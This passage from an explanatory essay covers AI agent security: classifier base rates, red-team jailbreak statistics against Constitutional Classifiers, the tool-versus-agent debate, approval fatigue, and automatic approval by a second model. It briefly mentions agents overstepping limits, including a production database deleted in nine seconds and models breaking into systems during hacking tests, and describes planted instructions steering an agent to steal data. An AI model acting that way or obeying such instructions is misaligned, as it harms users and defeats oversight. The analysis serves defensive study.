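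A proof of this kind covers every attack within its assumptions, which a score on a sample cannot do. But testers must still check that the real system meets those assumptions, for instance that every tool call passes through the gate. The method also requires the plan to be fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted, so it doesn't work for the many agents that choose each step as they go. And it covers only leaks, so a secure verdict would not guarantee that the 1,840 euros reach Harlow Paper.

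The definition can also be lenient. If suppliers may ask whether the bank balance equals a particular figure, an attack that reveals the whole balance does not violate the definition, because a supplier could have distinguished any two balances by asking a permitted question. A gate that denies everything also counts as secure, so Dongol says developers must check task completion separately.

### Why most of a filter's flags can be wrong

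Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and flags 0.05% of the rest. Both rates resemble published figures for Constitutional Classifiers, the 95% from the 2025 system of Sharma and colleagues and the 0.05% from its 2026 successor. The daily results would be:

harmful exchanges flagged = 100 × 0.95 = 95

harmless exchanges flagged = 9,999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 5,000

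share of flags that are right = 95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%

So a filter that sounds nearly perfect is wrong about 98% of the time when it flags something, because there are so many more harmless exchanges than harmful ones. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of models that monitor agents, gives the general formula for this share, called precision:

precision = π × Se / (π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp))

Here π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, Se is the share of harmful exchanges the filter catches, and Sp is the share of harmless ones it leaves alone.

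Catching all 100 harmful exchanges would raise precision only to 2.0%, while cutting the rate of false flags from 0.05% to 0.005% would raise it to 16%. Precision would also reach 16% with the same filter if 1,000 of the exchanges were harmful. Since nobody knows how many exchanges are harmful, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible values. In its example, precision falls from 47.6% to 8.3% when attacks drop from 1% to 0.1% of traffic.

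Whether 1.9% is good enough depends on what a flag does. If it only causes a refusal, the filter refuses one harmless exchange in 2,000, which most users would never notice. If it closed the user's account, the company would punish about 53 innocent people for every guilty one (assuming one flag per person). If staff spent five minutes reviewing each flag, the work would take about 425 hours a day, or more than 50 full-time reviewers. At the bookkeeping company, which has 200 chats a day, the same filter would produce about one false flag every ten days, so someone could review every flag.

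### How little a few red-team findings can show

Anthropic also paid outside attackers, known as red-teamers, to look for ways around its Constitutional Classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a serious weakness if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The next table adds 95% confidence intervals to their counts.

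| System | Serious weaknesses | Queries | Weaknesses per 100,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Final system, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

The intervals assume that discoveries happen independently at a constant rate. If the expected number is λ, the probability of finding two or fewer is:

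e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

For the exchange classifier, the probability of two or fewer findings falls to 2.5% at λ = 7.2, the highest expected number reasonably compatible with two findings. There were about 226,000 queries, so dividing 7.2 by 2.26 gives an upper limit of 3.2 per 100,000 queries. The lower limit comes from λ = 0.24, where the probability of two or more findings is also 2.5%.

All four intervals overlap widely. Overlap alone does not rule out a real difference, but a direct comparison also provides only weak evidence that the exchange classifier is better than the older system. If it were no better, chance would still produce a drop in the discovery rate at least as large as the apparent halving about one time in four. To detect a true halving with 80% probability, Anthropic would need roughly 2 million queries against each system.

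Combining the results for the three newer systems strengthens the evidence a little. Together they had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries, and chance would produce a result that favorable only about 4% or 5% of the time. The newer designs are probably better than the old one, but the counts provide almost no evidence about which of the three is best.

These calculations understate the uncertainty. One attacker may send thousands of variations on a single idea, so the queries are not independent. Anthropic also changed the model behind the filter, the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns.

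The most worrying attack is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for nearly every forbidden question in a field. In the bounty program, nobody found one for the cascade that got answers to all eight questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model's. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools. In about 1,700 hours of testing on the final system, nobody found a method that answered all eight questions in even half that detail. That is encouraging, but participants in the same kind of program had missed attacks on the cascade that better-equipped people could find.

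### A checklist for the tester

- Test each part alone and then the whole system, and judge the result by what reached the bank or the user.
- Repeat every test that involves a model, because its verdicts vary between runs, and start each run with the test machine in the same state.
- Delete a rule, then put it back and crash a check. Confirm that a test notices the missing rule and that no payment leaves during the crash.
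- Let attackers study the refusals and try again. Include people who did not build the system, and hold back some attacks until the rules are final.
- Report false refusals and completed tasks beside attacks blocked, with the number of tests behind each figure.

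## The pressure to connect models to real-world actions

Suppose the bookkeeping assistant passes all its tests and then pays suppliers for six months without a mistake. Somebody will ask why the finance manager still has to approve every payment over 1,000 euros. The manager is slow, goes on holiday in August and has never refused a payment. Raising the threshold to 5,000 euros takes a minute, and the office would benefit the same afternoon, but the harm might not appear for years.

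Researchers argued about this pressure long before capable agents existed, in a debate over whether advanced AI should act at all.

### Oracles and tools

One proposal was to build an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways of controlling one. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous, partly because it could manipulate people through its answers.

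Karnofsky (2012), who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of an institute that studied the dangers of superhuman AI. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, ignore it or change the settings.

According to Karnofsky, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would best serve some aim. A tool then displays the result, while an agent carries it out. He thought programmers could freely choose either second step in nearly all software, and he expected advanced AI to take the form of tools by default.

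Karnofsky was right that deciding and acting can be separated, but for the same reason they are easy to reconnect. A programmer can turn an adviser into an agent just by replacing the code that displays the answer with code that executes it. Willison did this for a language model in a few dozen lines of Python.

### Gwern's reply

Four years later, the writer Gwern Branwen predicted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose to agents. He argued that systems that act are worth more to their owners than systems that only advise, and that they also become more intelligent.

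The pressure to connect models to real-world actions is partly economic. People want results, and when a model only gives advice, someone still has to do the work. A driver who asks for directions, for example, wants to be at the destination, preferably without driving.

That somebody also sets the pace. Suppose the bookkeeping assistant prepares a payment in one minute and the finance manager takes four minutes to approve it. A model that works ten times faster cuts the total only from 5 minutes to 4.1. In general, if people account for a share h of the time, no improvement in the AI can speed up the whole process by more than:

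maximum speedup = 1/h

If a manager takes 4 minutes of a 5-minute process (h = 0.8), speeding up the model can make the whole process at most 1.25 times faster. Removing the manager makes it five times faster, from 5 minutes to 1. With a model that takes 0.1 minutes instead of 1, removing the manager makes the process 41 times faster, from 4.1 minutes to 0.1. The temptation to remove the person therefore grows as models improve. Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading, where a firm whose staff account for half the delay can never more than double its speed while they stay involved.

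Keeping a person involved may not improve the result. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program suggested moves and the person picked among them. From around 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square. People who mostly supervise also lose the skill to notice when the machine is wrong.

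Acting also helps a system learn. Suppose the finance manager wants to see every payment above a certain amount, and a model has to discover that amount to within 10 euros. The amount is somewhere between 0 and 10,000 euros. The model would need roughly 1,000 randomly chosen past payments to learn it. If the model can choose which amounts to ask about, it can start at 5,000 euros and halve the range with every question. Ten questions are enough, because 10,000 divided by 2¹⁰ (1,024) is just under 10.

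Gwern finds the same advantage at every level of machine learning. Networks do better when they select which parts of an input to focus on, and training goes faster when the program picks its own examples. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, which took it into positions that no human game had reached. Gwern also gives a short general proof that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions.

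This second half is a weaker reason for a company to give a model its bank credentials than it seems, because most of the actions on Gwern's list happen inside a computer, during training or calculation. A model can learn by acting in a simulated office and then work as an adviser in a real one. Similarly, AlphaGo became superhuman at Go by choosing moves, but a person could still place its stones on the board.

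Language models acquired much of their knowledge the way a tool learns, by predicting text that people had already written. But Gwern notes that GPT-3, an early model trained this way, could imitate agents well. Such an adviser is therefore more capable than the essay's argument would suggest, and it needs little more than a harness to become an agent.

The economic half of the argument does not depend on any of this. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters, or worry about many systems failing at once could slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

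### What had happened by late 2026

Agents have quickly gained access to tools that act on the world. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, sorted them into tools that read data, analyze it, or change something, such as a file or a bank balance. Tools that change something rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

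Stein measured use by counting downloads, which was possible for about 42,500 of the tools, so the figures don't measure what agents did with them. Software development accounted for 90% of downloads. Most of the tools that change something support work of medium importance, such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions were growing fast.

The increase came from general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. The agent's clicks and shell commands in these tools are also the hardest actions for a policy gate to check.

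Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) also report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Codex largely replaced ChatGPT for work inside OpenAI, while adoption elsewhere was lower and more uneven. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports over 5 million weekly users in June, about 20% of them knowledge workers rather than developers. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that all the data come from OpenAI, which sells the product.

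AI advisers are still widely used, however. *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, gives OpenAI's totals for late September as over 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT and over 35 million for its agents, Codex and the related ChatGPT Work. That is about 34 chatbot users for each agent user. Many people want only an explanation or a draft, and an agent adds little to those. Gwern's prediction has been most accurate where people previously had to carry out the advice by hand, as programmers did.

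People also give an agent more freedom as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and intervening. That works for a file edit, which the user can reverse, but it would not have helped PocketOS, whose database was gone in nine seconds.

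On Anthropic's public interface for developers, 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex. One likely reason for the difference is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

### Approval fatigue

*Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that Claude Code's original approval prompts prevent users from starting a large task and walking away. The constant prompts also wear down the attention users need to review them, an effect known as approval fatigue.

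Users accepted 93% of these prompts in Anthropic's earlier count and 97% in a later one. A high acceptance rate is weak evidence of fatigue, since most requests are harmless. Stronger evidence is that, according to Anthropic, the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them but only 3% of the individual requests. Users care about what a plan describes, whereas requests for single commands all look alike after the first fifty. Anthropic's paid testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 prompts.

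Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Some of these rules allowed every command, and others allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

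A simple calculation shows how attention runs out. Suppose an employee receives 200 prompts a day, one of them harmful, and has 20 minutes a day to deal with them. A careful check takes a minute and catches a harmful request 90% of the time, while a glance catches it 5% of the time. These rates are invented for the example. If the employee reads a share a of the prompts carefully, choosing them at random, the chance of catching the harmful one is:

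chance = 0.90a + 0.05(1 − a)

| Prompts a day | Share read carefully | Chance of catching the harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 90% |
| 50 | 40% | 39% |
| 100 | 20% | 22% |
| 200 | 10% | 13.5% |

The measured rates give an even worse result. If the employee catches 17% of harmful requests during the first 50 prompts and 5% during the other 150, and the day's one harmful request is equally likely to come at any point, the chance of catching it is (50 × 0.17 + 150 × 0.05) / 200 = 8%. With one harmful request a day, 18 or 19 out of 20 would get through over 20 working days.

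Vendors have responded in two ways. One is to run the agent in a sandbox, where it can act without asking the user. But somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and Anthropic acknowledges that any task needing the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. The other is to have a second model approve actions automatically, as in Claude Code's auto mode. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps too. If the second model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

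Anthropic has a reasonable case for the change, because for many users the realistic alternative was no check at all. Some of its supporting evidence is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic also reports that business customers who use automatic approval complete about 25% more code changes. This may again reflect who chose it, but the figure is still hard for a manager to ignore.

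Willison accepts that automatically approving an agent's actions is better than constantly prompting the user, but wants independent confirmation that it resists attacks. One worry is that a software package's instructions could tell the agent to use a data-stealing program to download files before running the tests, with every step looking like routine setup. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

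Some enthusiasts also keep manual approval for certain work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses automatic approval for all coding but switches back to manual approval when the agent reviews other people's code. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

The incidents of summer 2026 did not visibly slow the push to connect models to real-world actions. Anthropic announced Claude Code's new default on 7 August, eight days after disclosing its models' break-ins during hacking tests. Claude Code runs under different conditions, so the announcements don't contradict each other. Still, a more cautious industry might have waited, since TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists similar incidents involving Meta and Moonshot AI from the same weeks.

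### Boundaries that reduce the need for approval

A boundary can also give an agent more freedom, because nobody has to approve an action that fixed rules allow. TechTarget's *Why AI systems need a boundary between reasoning and execution*, an opinion piece by the engineer Varun Raj, argues that companies can't expand their use of autonomous systems without such a boundary. Raj offers no measurements, but a Microsoft-led team has made some.

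In earlier comparisons, agents with information-flow labels, such as FIDES, completed fewer tasks than ordinary agents. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that these comparisons let the ordinary agent act without approval, whereas many real products make it ask a person before each consequential action. They therefore counted how many approvals each agent would need across the tasks it completed, and how many tasks it could complete with none.

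They also built a new agent, Prudentia, on top of FIDES. Its planner has access to the labels and the rules, so it can look for a route that needs no approval. It can also ask the user to endorse a whole document. If an auditor emails the bookkeeping company a list of ten corrections to the ledger, an employee can declare the email trustworthy once instead of approving each change separately. The table gives the results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini.

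| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before consequential actions | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Labels alone cut approvals by a third, while the agent completed just as many tasks. The ordinary agent needed about 2.9 times as many approvals as Prudentia. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia's advantage over FIDES was clearer (19.2 approvals against 36.8), though it completed slightly fewer tasks.

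On WASP, a test in which agents use simulated websites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. The ordinary agent needed one to four approvals per task, and attacks diverted it in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. The tasks suited Prudentia because an agent can post a comment or upvote a post, as they required, without reading what strangers have written.

In the example with 200 prompts, dividing the number by 2.9 leaves 69. In the same 20 minutes, the employee could read 29% of them carefully. If the harmful prompt is among the 69, the chance of catching it would rise from 13.5% to about 30%.

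Kolluri and colleagues did not involve real people in their experiments. They assumed that a person would approve every legitimate request and stop every attack, but the paid testers fell far short of that. Endorsement also makes each decision matter more, because an employee who carelessly endorses an email with a planted instruction has approved everything the agent does because of it. The labels guard only against planted text, and Kolluri and colleagues say that labels cannot replace a person who catches the model's own mistakes. The finance manager, who might notice that 1,840 has become 18,400, would still have to look at large payments.

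### From adviser to free agent

A company can choose something between a pure adviser and an agent that can do anything. The table shows four levels of access for the bookkeeping assistant.

| Level | What the assistant may do | In its favor | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Look up whether the company has paid a bill | It cannot change the ledger or move money | It can still leak what it reads, and staff may act on a wrong answer |
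| Propose only | Prepare payments for the manager to send | A person decides on every payment | The manager sets the pace and reads less carefully as requests increase |
| Reversible actions | File invoices, or queue payments that the bank holds overnight | Most work proceeds without waiting | Somebody has to notice an error while it is still possible to undo it |
| All actions | Pay suppliers immediately | Work continues at night and on weekends | Nobody can take back a wrong payment |

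Giving a model read-only access is a good place to start, and it is enough for questions about bills. Letting a model only propose actions suits a small number of important decisions, which people do examine, as the 39% rejection rate for plans suggests. This approach stops working when there are hundreds of small decisions.

For most office work, the best compromise seems to be letting an agent take reversible actions on its own and having a person approve the irreversible ones. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If an agent took 200 actions a day at that rate, a person would have to approve one or two of them and could spend ten minutes or more on each. The true share may be higher, because Claude classified each call in isolation and about half the calls came from software engineering. An agent can also be wrong about what it is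 able to undo.

Payments are normally final, but if the bank holds them overnight, they can be reversed for a few hours. The assistant could then queue small payments by itself, and the manager could review them in one daily list.

Full access is hardest to justify for a company whose suppliers can wait a day. It makes more sense when waiting is expensive and each mistake is small, as when buying cheap office supplies with a prepaid card.

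These levels work best when a company sets them for each tool. The assistant could read the mailbox and file invoices without asking, but still need the manager for large payments. A general-purpose tool bypasses these settings. An assistant with a browser logged in to the bank has full access, whatever level the company chose for the payment tool. The growth Stein found in general-purpose tools may therefore matter more than the overall growth in tools for action.

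### What governments have asked for

Official documents have done little to slow the move to wider access. In 2026, NIST issued a request for information on how to secure agents, and Reid and colleagues wrote a report to the Australian government, but neither document places limits on anyone.

CISA's 2025 guidance advises operators to keep people involved. Following this advice would slow an operator down, but the guidance is voluntary and covers only industrial plants and similar systems.

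Stein proposes that regulators monitor the tools agents can use as well as what models write, and has tested the idea in a trial with the UK's financial authorities. Public tools can give early warning. For example, an unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own in April and August 2025. Regulators who saw downloads of payment tools rising could prepare before banks had to deal with large numbers of agents. But this monitoring tracks agents' growing access to tools without restricting it, and it misses tools that companies write for themselves.

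The bookkeeping company's payment tool is one of those. If the company raised the manager's threshold to 5,000 euros, no regulator would learn of it from the public download figures, and neither NIST's questions nor CISA's advice would prevent the change.
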